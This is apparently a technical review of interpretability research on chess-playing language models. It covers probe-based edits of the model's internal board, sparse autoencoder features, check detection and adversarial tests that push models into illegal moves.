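Editing every position also has a drawback. Karvonen trained the probe only at the full stops before White's moves, where "my pawn" means a white pawn. Before Black's moves, the same direction should represent a black pawn, and the white pawn on c2 should appear as "your pawn". If so, the edit at those positions subtracts a black pawn that was never there and leaves the white pawn in place. The edit also applies to letters and digits partway through a move, where, as *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*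 notes, the true board state is unclear. Some of the remaining illegal moves may come from editing at positions the probe wasn't trained on.

### Choosing the scale

The edited model keeps moving the deleted piece if the scale is too small, and a scale that is too large ruins its output. Karvonen therefore tried different scales and layers and reported the best result for each model, though he says the search was not exhaustive.

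He appears to have made this choice on the same games he used to measure success. The script takes its positions from the test half of the data and compares scales on them. The probes were trained on separate games. Choosing settings on the test positions slightly inflates the 92.0%, but he chose only the layers and the scale this way, which couldn't plausibly produce a gain of 51 points.

Many of the 5,000 positions are similar, because the stored script takes up to 30 of White's moves from each of 200 games, and neighbouring positions often differ by only one turn. The sample also includes few endgames, where the board is emptier and the text is longer.

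To see how much better the edit could work, Karvonen varied its scale by position and kept whichever value gave legal moves. This raised the rate of legal moves to about 98%, which he presents as an upper bound. Choosing the scale this way requires checking the moves against the rules of chess, so it isn't a usable method.

Luck may also account for part of the gain. For sampled moves, the script keeps the highest number of legal moves that any scale achieved in each position. Suppose two scales both gave legal moves 92% of the time, with failures spread evenly across positions. Sampling five moves at each scale and keeping the better set would raise the average to 97.6%. Real failures probably cluster in difficult positions, which would make this effect smaller. Karvonen doesn't specify whether the 98% refers to sampled moves or to the most likely one.

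### Methods that did worse

A fixed scale moves the stream by the same distance in every position, even though the probe's score for the piece varies. Karvonen tried adjusting the scale so that the score always ended at the same target t:

s = (x · w − t)/(v · w)

Here v is the edit vector and s is the scale for that position. With x = (3, 1, 3), w = v = (1, 0, 0) and a target of −10, s is 13 and the new stream is (−10, 1, 3), whose score is exactly the target. A target of −10 worked well, but the legal move rate was 1 to 2 points lower than with a fixed scale. If later layers used exactly the probe's score to determine whether the pawn is there, setting that score precisely would probably have helped.

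Karvonen also tried three other approaches:

- adding the "empty" vector for the square as well as subtracting the piece, which lowered the success rate
- setting the scale by projection, according to how far the stream already points along the edit vector
- gradient descent on the activations, the method that Li and colleagues had used in Othello.

None of them beat plain subtraction, but he cautions that a more complicated method might have beaten it with one more adjustment.

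The published script labels its output as using no "empty" vector, but it never passes that setting to the function that performs the edit. Rerunning the script unchanged therefore uses the function's defaults, which subtract the piece vector and add the "empty" vector in equal amounts.

### Blurred pawns

In his example, Karvonen drew heat maps of the probe's scores for white pawns before and after the edit. The pawn on c2 disappeared from the second map, but the other white pawns also became less distinct. He presents this fading as an unintended side effect and does not measure how often it occurs across the 5,000 positions.

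Removing one pawn almost inevitably changes the scores for some others, because a score stays the same only if its probe direction is perpendicular to the direction of the edit. The 64 probes at one layer have 64 × 13 = 832 columns, each a direction in a 512-dimensional space, and at most 512 directions in that space can all be perpendicular to one another.

The model might also become less certain about the other pawns because it has learned which pawn positions tend to occur together. In human games, a missing c-pawn usually means that pieces have been exchanged nearby, which often leaves the surrounding pawns on different squares. The heat maps can't distinguish this effect from simple overlap between the directions.

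Either way, the blurring could explain some of the 8% of moves that remain illegal. The edited board has one piece missing, but several pieces may be uncertain on the model's internal board.

### What the text still provides

The edit leaves the game's text unchanged, including the "+" that PGN adds to a move that gives check. The opponent must respond to a check by ending the attack on the king. In *Checking out models*, a short account of a research bootcamp project, Yusuf tested how much the 8-layer Chess-GPT depends on the "+". When the player to move was in check, 99.3% of the model's moves were legal with the "+" in the text, but only 57.6% were legal without it.

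The model therefore seems to rely heavily on the "+" symbol, rather than the position of the pieces, to detect checks. This doesn't undermine the 6.6%, since no symbol in the text marks c2 as empty. But when White is in check, the "+" can make the edited model more likely to play moves that answer the check, regardless of how the edit changed its decoded board. Some of its legal moves on the edited board may therefore result more from the text than from the edit.

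The drop to 57.6% probably overstates the model's dependence on the "+". Every check in the training games had a "+", so removing it gives the model false evidence that there is no check. After Yusuf and his colleagues trained the model on another 10,000 games without the symbol, it made legal moves 92.2% of the time when the "+" was missing. The original training used 16 million games, so improvement from so few more suggests that the model already had much of what it needed to detect checks from the positions of the pieces.

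### How the model arrives at a board

Karvonen's experiments change the decoded board but don't explain how the model computes it. PGN makes this computation difficult. To process "Nf3", a model has to put a knight on f3, work out which knight could have moved there, and clear the square it came from, which the text doesn't name. Chess-GPT also reads the move one character at a time. If its internal board labels pieces as "mine" and "yours", every label has to switch after each move.

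*Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) proposes an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN games computes the board state. This account could make edits more precise. If researchers knew which components compute that a piece is on a square, they could change those components' output before later layers use it, instead of subtracting the same probe vector at every character in the game.

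## Control vectors and edit size in a second chess model

Karvonen compared the edited model only with the unedited one, so his results don't show whether another vector of the same length would have worked as well. Davis and colleagues tested this on a different move-string model, with almost half a million edits. Random vectors hardly ever changed the model's preferred move, while vectors from a probe nearly always did.

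### A model that reads squares

The model has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Davis and colleagues trained it on a single pass through 94 million Lichess games from June 2023, written in UCI notation with each square as a token and an extra token when a pawn promotes. On games from 2013, the model produced legal moves 99.9% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the model of Toshniwal and colleagues. Most of its illegal moves came just after a promotion, and promotions account for about one token in a thousand.

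The probes label pieces as white or black, where Karvonen used "mine" and "yours". This difference is small because Davis and colleagues trained a separate probe for each phase of a turn (White's start square, White's end square, Black's start square, Black's end square, and promotions). Apart from promotions, each phase belongs to one player, so within each phase "white" always means "mine" or always means "yours". Linear probes with colour labels failed in Othello because they had to cover both players' turns at once.

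There is some evidence that the phase matters to this kind of model. Davis and Sukthankar examined the 144 attention heads, which bring information forward from earlier tokens, in Toshniwal and colleagues' model, which splits moves into tokens in the same way. They sorted 37 of the heads into four regular patterns that follow the rhythm of the notation. Some heads read mainly earlier start squares when the model is choosing a start square, and others read only one player's moves.

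The new probes did best in layers 6 to 8, where they classified 95% of squares correctly, compared with 78% for a probe on the model's input before the first layer. They got an average of 3.2 squares wrong per board, while Karvonen's best probes got about 0.26 wrong. The training positions may explain part of the gap, because Davis and colleagues took them from the last five tokens of each game, when many pieces have left their usual squares. They then used these probes to edit positions near the start of games, and the edits still worked.

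### Legal move probability mass

Karvonen sampled five moves and counted the legal ones. Davis and colleagues instead add up the probability that the model gives to legal tokens, a measure they call legal move probability mass (LMPM):

LMPM(B) = sum of p(v) over every token v that can form part of a legal move on board B

Suppose a model is about to choose White's first start square, and we delete the pawn on e2. The probabilities below are invented.

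| Start square | Before the edit | After the edit | Legal on the original board | Legal without the e2 pawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2 (pawn) | 0.60 | 0.05 | yes | no |
| d2 (pawn) | 0.25 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| g1 (knight) | 0.14 | 0.35 | yes | yes |
| e1 (king) | 0.01 | 0.10 | no | yes |

Before the edit, the LMPM is 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.14 = 0.99 on the original board and 0.25 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.40 on the board without the pawn. After the edit, the two figures are 0.90 and 0.95.

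LMPM involves no sampling, so luck can't affect it, but it covers only one token. Choosing g1 counts as legal if the knight there has any legal move, even if the model would then move it to an illegal square. Karvonen's legal move rate required the whole move to be legal, so an LMPM of 0.90 is a slightly weaker result than a legal move rate of 90%.

### How long the edit vector is

Karvonen set the length of his edits directly. Davis and colleagues use a formula that also involves the activation:

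x' = x + η ‖LayerNorm(x)‖ u/‖u‖

Here u is the edit vector and η is the scale. LayerNorm, a standard step in transformers, subtracts the mean of the numbers in a vector and divides by their standard deviation.

Scaling up x does not make the edit longer, because LayerNorm removes the length of x. For both x = (3, 1, 3) and x = (30, 10, 30), it gives (0.71, −1.41, 0.71), which has length √3, or about 1.73. With 768 numbers the length is √768, or about 27.7, so a scale of 0.5 moves the stream by about 13.9 whatever the stream's length, which is a proportionally smaller edit for a long stream than for a short one. LayerNorm in GPT-2 also applies learned weights, which change this figure somewhat but don't restore the original length.

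Davis and colleagues chose η = 0.5 after tests in which smaller values had little or no effect and values above 5 made the model output nonsense.

### Random vectors and borrowed activations

As in Karvonen's test, the researchers subtracted the probe's vector for one piece, here the piece on the square the model was most likely to choose next. They then repeated the test with other vectors.

Across 498,058 edits, a random vector of the same length as the probe vector left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time. The probe vector left it unchanged 0.05% of the time. The mean LMPM on the board without the piece was 0.888. In a second batch of tests, the unedited model scored 0.410 on such boards, almost the same as Karvonen's unedited models.

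The results with random vectors show that the size of the edit alone doesn't explain why the model moves off its preferred piece. But random vectors are a fairly weak control. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√768, or 0.036. A random vector therefore changes the probe's score for the piece by only about 4% as much as the probe vector does. Davis and colleagues don't report results for the probe vector of a different piece, which would be a harder control because it points in a direction the model is more likely to use.

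Davis and colleagues' other comparison vector was the model's own activation from six tokens later in the same game. After they added it, the mean LMPM was 0.550 on the original board and 0.620 on the board six tokens later. They conclude that a random vector contains too little information and a later activation contains too much.

The later activation is hard to interpret as a control. The researchers added it to the current stream without removing the existing activation, so the model received a blend of two positions. Six tokens also normally make three single moves, after which it is the other player's turn. The two averages add up to 1.17, so at least 17% of the probability went to tokens that count as legal on both boards. White's start squares on one board and Black's on another should overlap much less than that, so the article may not describe this comparison exactly.

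### What "88% success" means

The article's abstract reports "an 88% success rate" for the linear probe edits. This appears to be the mean LMPM of 0.888, which is not the share of edits that succeeded. The same mean could come from edits that each put 88.8% of the probability on legal tokens, or from a mixture in which 88.8% of edits put all of it there and the rest put none.

If every edit had either worked completely or failed completely, a mean of 0.888 would give a standard deviation of √(0.888 × 0.112), or about 0.32. The actual standard deviation was 0.19, so many edits must have worked partially. Illegal tokens received 0.112 of the probability on average, so they can have received half or more of it in at most 22.4% of edits, which means legal tokens received most of it in at least 77%.

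A high LMPM on the edited board could come from just suppressing the piece's moves. This is a bigger concern here than with Chess-GPT, because the edit targets the piece on e2 and the token the model must avoid is also "e2". Comparing the original and edited boards ruled this out for Chess-GPT, but that comparison isn't possible here because Davis and colleagues plot the probe edit's scores on the original board without stating an average.

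### Moving two pawns at once

One of their examples avoids this problem because it changes how the model treats a piece without editing that piece. The game begins e2e4 d7d5, the Scandinavian Defence. White's pawn on e4 can capture the black pawn on d5, and the model gives this pawn 75.8% of the probability.

Davis and colleagues then edit four squares together, where p is the probe's column for a black pawn:

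u = W(d7)[p] + W(e5)[p] − W(d5)[p] − W(e7)[p]

The two subtractions remove the black pawns from d5 and e7, and the two additions put them on d7 and e5. The result is the board after e2e4 e7e5. White's e4 pawn now has no legal move, because the black pawn on e5 blocks it and it has nothing to capture.

After the edit, the e4 pawn receives negligible probability and the d2 pawn receives 76%. The edit vector does not refer to e4 or to white pawns. The simplest explanation is that the model computes the white pawn's possible moves from the black pawns. An edit that only lowered the score of the moved piece should not have affected e4.

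The 76% for the d2 pawn is less convincing. After e2e4 e7e5, human players usually move the knight on g1, so if the edit had fully replaced the old board with the new one, the model should probably give the knight a higher probability than the pawn. The real game e2e4 e7e5 leads to the same board, so one could give the model those moves as text and compare its probabilities with those after the edit. Davis and colleagues don't report this comparison. They present the example, a single position, as a simple demonstration.

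### Layers, squares and colours

In a preprint of the same article, Davis and colleagues also break the results down by layer. Edits before layer 1 or just after it had very little effect, those at layer 3 had a substantial one, and those after layer 7 were less successful. Layers 3 to 7 were best for editing, while the probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8. Karvonen and Baldwin also found that editing worked best at earlier layers than probing in their own models. Davis and colleagues suggest that early edits fail because the model hasn't yet encoded the information, and late edits fail because the model has already used it.

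The preprint describes these results as a breakdown of the same 498,058 edits, which is difficult to reconcile with the headline figure that the model's top choice stayed the same only 0.05% of the time. If even a few per cent of those edits had very little effect, that figure should have been far higher. The main comparison may have left out the weak layers or edited several layers together. The published version omits the breakdown.

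Success also varied by square. Among about 286,000 edits to black pieces, the worst results came from removing a black queen from White's back row, especially from a1. Davis and colleagues suspect a link with the model's difficulty in predicting promotions, since black pawns promote on that row. The number of tests doesn't explain the pattern in general, since removing a black bishop was much less successful on b7 than on b6, although b7 had far more tests.

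The preprint also examines how the probe directions relate to each other. Davis and colleagues trained one extra probe to read only a piece's type and another to read only its colour, and found that

W(black pawn) ≈ W(pawn) + W(black)

and likewise for the other pieces. If the model uses these directions separately, subtracting "black" and adding "white" might turn a black pawn into a white one, but they didn't try this. The relation may also come partly from the labels. Every example of a black pawn is also an example of a pawn and of a black piece, so the three probes learn from overlapping data. Lee and colleagues ran into a similar problem in Othello, where random codes for the same boards reproduced some of the structure they had found in the model.

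### Smaller edits after the first few moves

The best size for an edit depends on how far the game has gone. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) removed the piece the model would have moved at each point in the first 25 moves of 500 games. They tried scales from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05. With a suitable scale, such as 0.3, the mean LMPM on the edited board was 92% at every stage except the first move. A scale slightly too large or too small made the edit much worse, and the range of good scales shifted and narrowed as the game went on.

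They approximate the centre of the good range at move x with the formula

H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ

For moves 1 and 5, this gives

H(1) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.368 = 0.558

H(5) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.0067 = 0.305

Almost all of the decline happens in the first few moves. The formula gives 0.395 at move 2, 0.335 at move 3, and effectively 0.3 from move 5 onwards. The researchers describe the first move as an exception, because it needs a larger scale and tolerates one that is much too large. Without that move, the exponential curve describes a drop of about 0.1, or two steps on their grid. Several other curves that fall quickly and then level off could probably fit the data.

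The 2026 comparison may therefore have used edits that were too strong. It used a scale of 0.5 throughout, but tested positions 5 to 35 tokens into the game (roughly moves 2 to 9), where the formula gives scales between 0.30 and 0.40. This might account for some of the difference between its mean LMPM of 0.888 and the 92% found here.

Davis and Sukthankar measured how LMPM varies with scale and move number, but their explanation for the pattern is untested. They hypothesise that each new token contributes proportionally less to the residual stream, so later edits need a smaller scale. They also conjecture that the range of scales that work well narrows later in the game because the stream then holds more detailed information, which a large edit can overwrite.

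In its simplest form, the first idea doesn't fit the formula very well. If every token so far contributed equally, each token's share would halve between move 5 (about 20 tokens) and move 10 (about 40), but the recommended scale barely changes between those moves.

Another possibility is that the stream is longer at the first move. The edit formula ignores the stream's true length, so a longer stream would need a larger η for the same relative change. Comparing the stream's length at different moves would test this. The probes might also be less reliable at the first move if Davis and Sukthankar trained them on the last tokens of games, as in the later article, because very few games end there.

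### Two routes to the same position

Different sequences of moves, such as d2d4 g8f6 c2c4 and c2c4 g8f6 d2d4, can lead to the same board. Davis and colleagues claim that their model's activations depend on the position and not on the moves that led to it, a property they call Markovian. If so, an edit that works after one sequence should also work after the other.

To test this, they took 200,000 move sequences and grouped those that ended with the same board, keeping groups of at least 10. Within each group, they measured the cosine similarity between the last-token activations of every pair of sequences. They then subtracted the average similarity between activations in general. If activations depended only on the board, each pair in a group would have a similarity close to 1.

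They also computed an effect size, Cohen's d:

d = (mean similarity within groups − mean similarity in general) / standard deviation of similarity in general

A d of 2 means that sequences with the same board are two standard deviations more similar than random pairs. The table gives some of the results, where layer 0 is the input to the first layer.

| Layer | Extra similarity within groups | Cohen's d |
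|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.241 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.401 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 0.579 | 6.37 |
| 12 | 0.705 | 7.60 |

At every layer, random regrouping gave a result this large less than once in 1,000 tries. The similarity clearly rises with depth, although Cohen's d exaggerates the rise. Between layers 1 and 8, the extra similarity grew by a factor of 2.4, while d grew by a factor of 6.5. Cohen's d grew more because similarities between random pairs became less spread out, which shrank its denominator.

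Layer 0 shows that something other than the board can produce a positive result. Before the first layer, the vector contains only the last token and its position in the sequence. It can't represent the board, because the model hasn't yet combined information from earlier tokens. The extra similarity at layer 0 must come from sequences that end on the same square or have the same length.

Later layers can also use the moves themselves. A board that at least 10 of 200,000 sequences reach almost certainly comes from the opening, and different routes to an opening position usually consist of the same moves in a different order. If a layer only added up one vector for each token it had seen, the two routes in the example would produce identical sums, with a cosine similarity of 1, because they contain the same six tokens. This would happen even though the layer had computed nothing about the board.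 The comparison pairs would mostly differ in their moves and length, and often in whose turn it was.

Shared openings and equal length could therefore produce much of this effect, and the test can't show how much. The probes and edits are better evidence that the model tracks the board. A fairer baseline would compare equally long sequences that share most of their moves but end on different boards. One could also test the practical claim directly by applying the same edit after each route and comparing the resulting moves.

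Complete independence from the path to a position would be a fault in a chess model. A king that has moved and returned to its starting square can no longer castle, although the board may look the same as if it had never moved. The path can also hold clues about the players' strength, which can help a model trained to predict human moves.

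## Board edits built from sparse autoencoder features

Davis and colleagues built board edits from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for their chess model, but the edits had almost no effect. An SAE splits the residual stream into many small parts that a researcher might change one at a time. This looked like a way to avoid a problem Karvonen saw in Chess-GPT, where deleting a pawn with a probe vector can blur the model's representation of nearby pawns.

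### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A layer can represent more properties than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain the cost: reading along one direction also picks up any overlapping feature that is present. An SAE tries to recover the separate directions from the activations alone, without labels. It approximates the stream as

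x ≈ x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, b is a constant vector, and fᵢ is the activation of feature i, which is zero or positive. An encoder computes the activations from x, and a decoder adds the directions back together. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, pushes most activations to zero.

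There were two reasons to expect cleaner edits from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features than from probe directions. First, a probe is trained on labels, so its direction for a pawn on c2 can include anything that tends to accompany that pawn. An SAE is trained without labels, so it avoids this particular problem. Second, if each active feature represented one fact about the board, turning one off would leave the other facts unchanged.

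The training objective doesn't guarantee that second condition. Suppose a white pawn on e4 has the direction (1, 0), a white knight on f3 has the direction (0, 1), and x = (3, 4). Two separate features with activations 3 and 4 reconstruct x exactly with a penalty of 7λ, but a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5 does the same with a penalty of 5λ. If the two pieces often appear together, training favours the combined feature, and subtracting it removes both pieces.

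### Looking for the board among the features

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen and his co-authors trained more than 500 SAEs on the 8-layer Chess-GPT and scored them on two measures. Coverage is the F1 score of the best single feature for each of the 768 combinations of a square and a piece, averaged over all combinations. Board reconstruction uses features together. It selects every feature that, when active, indicates some piece on some square with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games, then uses those features to rebuild the boards of 1,000 other games.

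| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on Chess-GPT | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe on Chess-GPT | 0.98 | 0.98 |

These are the best scores for each method. A second table in the paper gives only 0.41 and 0.67 for SAEs on the board state, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. By either set of scores, the SAE features capture much of the board state, but less than a linear probe does.

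Coverage is lower than reconstruction because many features represent combinations of pieces. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a blog post about the paper, Karvonen gives the example of feature 172. When it is active, there is a 98% chance of a white knight on f3. When its activation is above half its maximum, there is also a 98% chance of a black bishop on g4. Such a feature can have high precision for the knight but be inactive in most positions with a white knight on f3. If it had perfect precision and were active in 30% of those positions, its F1 score would be 2 × 0.3/1.3, or 0.46. Several such features together can still identify the knight in most of those positions.

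Karvonen thinks low coverage isn't necessarily a fault in the SAE. Chess experts remember realistic arrangements of pieces much better than random ones, and the model might also store common arrangements rather than single squares. Either way, a feature like 172 is awkward for editing, because turning it off to remove the knight could also weaken the model's representation of the bishop.

### Two ways to build an edit vector

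The experiments on Chess-GPT only tested how well SAE features could be read, but Davis and colleagues also used them for editing. They trained one SAE for each layer of their 12-layer model on a billion tokens. Each SAE had 12,288 features for a 768-dimensional residual stream. Smaller SAEs had given noticeably worse reconstructions. They used a gated design, which decides whether a feature is active separately from how active it is. This keeps the sparsity penalty from shrinking the activations of active features.

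They built edit vectors in two ways:

- The decoded probe starts as a linear probe trained to read the board from the 12,288 feature activations. The SAE's decoder then turns the probe's weights into a direction in the stream.
- The contrastive difference applies contrastive activations to the SAE's features, comparing positions with and without a given piece on a given square.

The rest of the procedure, including the scale of 0.5, was the same as for their ordinary probe edits.

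### 41% with or without the edit

The SAE edits had almost no effect on the model. The article's abstract reports 88% success for probe edits and 41% for SAE edits, but the unedited model also had a mean LMPM of 41.0% on boards with the piece removed, because it still gives about 60% of its probability to moves by the missing piece.

Across 403,848 edits, Davis and colleagues did find a statistically significant improvement. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the edit had no real effect, was about 7 × 10⁻⁶ for the contrastive difference and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the decoded probe. They used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

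t = (m₁ − m₀)/√(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here m is a mean, s a standard deviation and n a number of measurements. Because n is in the denominator of the standard error, a large enough sample makes even a trivial difference statistically significant.

We can estimate the gains from the two p-values, which correspond to t of about 4.3 and 8.8. The standard deviation without an edit was 0.22, and the edited results probably varied about as much. If the 403,848 results were split equally between the control and the two kinds of edit, the standard error was about 0.00085, and the gains were roughly 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points. If each group had 403,848 results, the gains were about 0.2 and 0.4 points. Ordinary probe edits raised LMPM by 48 points. Davis and colleagues conclude that the improvement is too small to justify using these vectors.

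### Why the edits failed

Davis and colleagues think the likely cause is that SAEs train without supervision. The objective doesn't reward features for matching a piece or a square, so the SAE may break the stream into parts that reduce its training loss but mean little in chess. They consider this more important than information lost through sparsity. Feature 172 and the pawn-and-knight example show how such mixing could arise.

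Their probe results suggest that lost information mattered more than they say. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe classified correctly. A probe on the model's input, before the first layer, classified 78% correctly.

| Layer | Probe on the stream | Probe on SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 78 |
| 5 | 93 | 78 |
| 7 | 95 | 81 |
| 10 | 93 | 88 |

Mixed features alone shouldn't hurt a linear probe this much. Because the decoder is linear, a linear probe on the features can recover anything that a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ can, however the features divide it up. If the probe on the features can't recover the board state, either the reconstruction has lost it or the probe, with its 12,288 inputs, trained badly. The average cosine similarity between x and x̂ was 0.97, which still allows an error about a quarter as long as x, and much of the board information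 could be in that error.

The choice of layer is a further problem for SAE edits. Davis and colleagues found in a preprint that ordinary probe edits worked best at layers 3 to 7. At layers 3 to 5, the SAE features gave no better reading of the board than the model's input did. They gave their best reading at layer 10, where even good edits probably come too late.

Sparsity may be one reason for the loss. On average, only about 14 features were active at a time, while a chess board in the opening has around 30 pieces. That is too few for each piece to have its own feature, although pieces on their starting squares may not need one. The gated design is a less likely cause. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found similar peak scores for coverage and board reconstruction across several SAE designs, including gated ones, on chess and Othello models.

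The way the researchers built the vectors could also be at fault. Because the decoder is linear, decoding a difference between average features gives the same result as decoding every position first and then averaging:

decoded difference = mean of x̂ with the piece − mean of x̂ without it

So the contrastive difference is equivalent to ordinary contrastive activations computed on a lossy copy of the stream. It doesn't use the SAE's supposed advantage, the ability to pick out a few features and leave the rest. Davis and colleagues don't report the natural control, which is to compute the same difference on the original stream. If that also failed, the problem would be the averaging and not the SAE. The decoded probe has a different weakness. Its weights measure how strongly each feature indicates a pawn, but the decoder is designed to take each feature's activation as input.

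They also report SAE edits at only one scale. If an SAE vector had a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the probe vector, it would move the stream only a fifth as far in the direction that works. A larger scale might have had a visible effect, but it would also have caused larger changes in other directions. Some evidence from ordinary language models suggests that such choices matter. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, re-examined a benchmark on which SAE edits had steered a model's text poorly. They chose features using labelled data and set the strength separately for each one, whereas the original benchmark had used one strength for all. The edits then did nearly as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. This doesn't isolate the effect of strength, because they also changed how the features were chosen. They also found that the SAE's sparsity made little difference,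 which is weak evidence against blaming the 14 active features. However, steering a text towards baseball requires less precision than deleting one pawn.

The result is therefore best taken as a failure of these particular SAEs and vectors. SAE features have changed the moves of at least one other chess network, Maia-2, which takes the board and the players' ratings as input. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) improved Maia-2's play at low ratings by amplifying selected features.

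### Thirty features for check

SAE features can also change the predictions of a move-string model. Karvonen and his co-authors had found features in Chess-GPT that perfectly classified whether the player to move was in check. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg studied 30 of these features, all from a single 4,096-feature SAE attached after layer 6 of the 8-layer model. They did the project in five days and warn that it may contain bugs.

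Many of the 30 features were partly interpretable. One responded mostly to checks from a knight, another to checks from a rook or queen at the side of the king, and two to a rook or queen attacking from above. Almost all had unexplained exceptions. Kutasov and Steinberg say that many of the features are active only when there is a check, but stay inactive in many positions that have one. "Perfect" therefore can't mean that each feature detects every check, since a feature for knight checks misses most other checks.

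To edit the model, they encoded the stream, set all 30 features to 30% of their maximum activations, and decoded the result. They also corrected for the SAE's reconstruction error so that the edit would change little besides the chosen features. When the player wasn't in check, the score for "K", the letter that begins a king move, rose from about zero to far above that of any other character. When the player was in check, the score started fairly high and rose further.

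Kutasov and Steinberg take this as confirmation that the model uses the features to represent check. The edit affects the output, but it may not give the model a coherent belief that the king is under attack. It activated features for knights, bishops, rooks and queens together, while in a real game at most two pieces can give check at once. It also raised the scores of many characters that can't begin a move. Kutasov and Steinberg didn't test whether the model would complete a sensible king move, and they report no comparison with editing 30 other features. A player can also often answer a check by capturing or blocking the attacker instead of moving the king.

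Another of their tests suggests that the features depend heavily on the text. PGN marks every check with a "+", so in ordinary games a feature for "the king is in check" is active at the same times as one for "there was just a plus sign", and researchers can't use classification scores to distinguish them. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the "+", the 30 features almost never became active.

The model still made legal moves about 60% of the time, much as Yusuf found. They argue that this is more than one would expect from a model with no information about the check. When they cut the text just before a "+", the model predicted the symbol about 97% of the time, so it can detect a check from the preceding moves. Some of its information about checks must therefore lie outside these 30 features.

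En passant capture would make a better test, because no symbol in the text marks when one is available. The best SAE feature for it in Chess-GPT had an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.06 in an untrained model. If increasing that feature's activation made the model attempt the capture in positions where the rules forbid it, the plus sign that marks check couldn't explain the result.

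## Attacking the decoded board to make a model play illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) played 24 chess models against opponents designed to provoke illegal moves. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, they conclude that the board a probe decodes has no causal role in predicting the next token in most of the models. This seems to contradict Karvonen, who deleted pieces from Chess-GPT's decoded board and found that about nine in ten of its moves were legal on the board without those pieces. Different training data can't easily explain the disagreement, because some of the 24 models learned from the same collection of Lichess games as Chess-GPT.

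### Soundness

Balogh and Jelasity test for a property called soundness. A model is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished:

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every valid s where W(s) is not empty

Here s is the game so far, W(s) is the set of legal continuations, and m(s) is the model's choice. In the main tests, the model always outputs its most probable token.

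A model can be sound without knowing every legal move, as long as it finds one legal reply in every position. Earlier theoretical work shows that no model is guaranteed to learn the exact set of legal sequences from examples, even in languages much simpler than chess, but a model could still be sound in principle.

Soundness is a demanding standard because a single illegal move disproves it. The model trained in the ordinary way on Lichess games makes legal moves 99.85% of the time in games it has not seen. Games in that collection average 70 moves, counting each player's moves separately, so if mistakes were equally likely at every move, about one game in ten would contain an illegal move (1 − 0.9985⁷⁰ ≈ 0.10). Soundness also concerns only a model's output, so a person who sees every piece correctly would still be unsound if they occasionally overlooked a check and moved illegally.

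### Six datasets and four kinds of training

Like the model that Davis and colleagues edited successfully, these models have 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream and read UCI notation. Three of the datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which Stockfish plays White, and 16 million human games from Lichess. Balogh and Jelasity removed all games longer than 150 single moves.

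Four models were trained on each dataset. One learned to predict the next token in the usual way, and another learned to give equal probability to every legal next token. In the starting position, White can move eight pawns or two knights, so the target probability for each of those ten start squares is 0.1. Once the model has read g1, the targets for f3 and h3 are 0.5 each. The second objective matters most for games between good players, where ordinary training gives a model little reason to distinguish an illegal move from a terrible one.

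The remaining two models combined one of these objectives with a linear board probe. Training minimised the sum of the model's loss and the probe's loss, which rewarded the model for making the correct board easy for the probe to read. Only the six models with ordinary training are move-string models, since the others received extra information about the rules or the board.

For models trained without a probe, Balogh and Jelasity fitted one afterwards on 50,000 games. Every probe in the study reads the last layer.

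### Opponents that look for mistakes

The opponent always plays White and makes only legal moves. It succeeds if the model, playing Black, answers with an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

The most direct opponent looks one move ahead. It checks how probable the model's most likely illegal reply would be after each of its own legal moves, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. If the probability is 0.001 after b1c3, 0.004 after a2a3 and 0.02 after d1h5, the opponent plays d1h5. If it can keep raising the probability, an illegal reply eventually becomes the model's most probable move.

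A second opponent attacks the probe. It also tries each legal move, but plays the one that makes the decoded board most wrong, as measured by the probe's loss. If the model uses the decoded board to choose its moves, misleading the probe should make the model play illegal moves.

Balogh and Jelasity compare these with three simpler opponents. One plays at random, and another plays the move the model gives the highest probability. The third, taken from work by Vafa and colleagues on implicit world models, plays the legal move the model gives the lowest probability.

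Each opponent played 1,000 games against each model, starting from openings of ten single moves taken from the training data. For the Lichess model, Balogh and Jelasity also tried random legal openings of 20, 40 and 60 single moves. The table gives the percentage of games in which the opponent succeeded against models with ordinary training.

| White's choice of move | Random-10M | Lichess-16M | Lichess, 20 random moves | Lichess, 40 | Lichess, 60 |
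|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of an illegal reply | 97.2 | about 38.5 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |
| Largest probe error | 54.1 | about 6 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 24.5 |
| Least likely move | 51.6 | about 7 | 16.5 | 27.0 | 37.4 |
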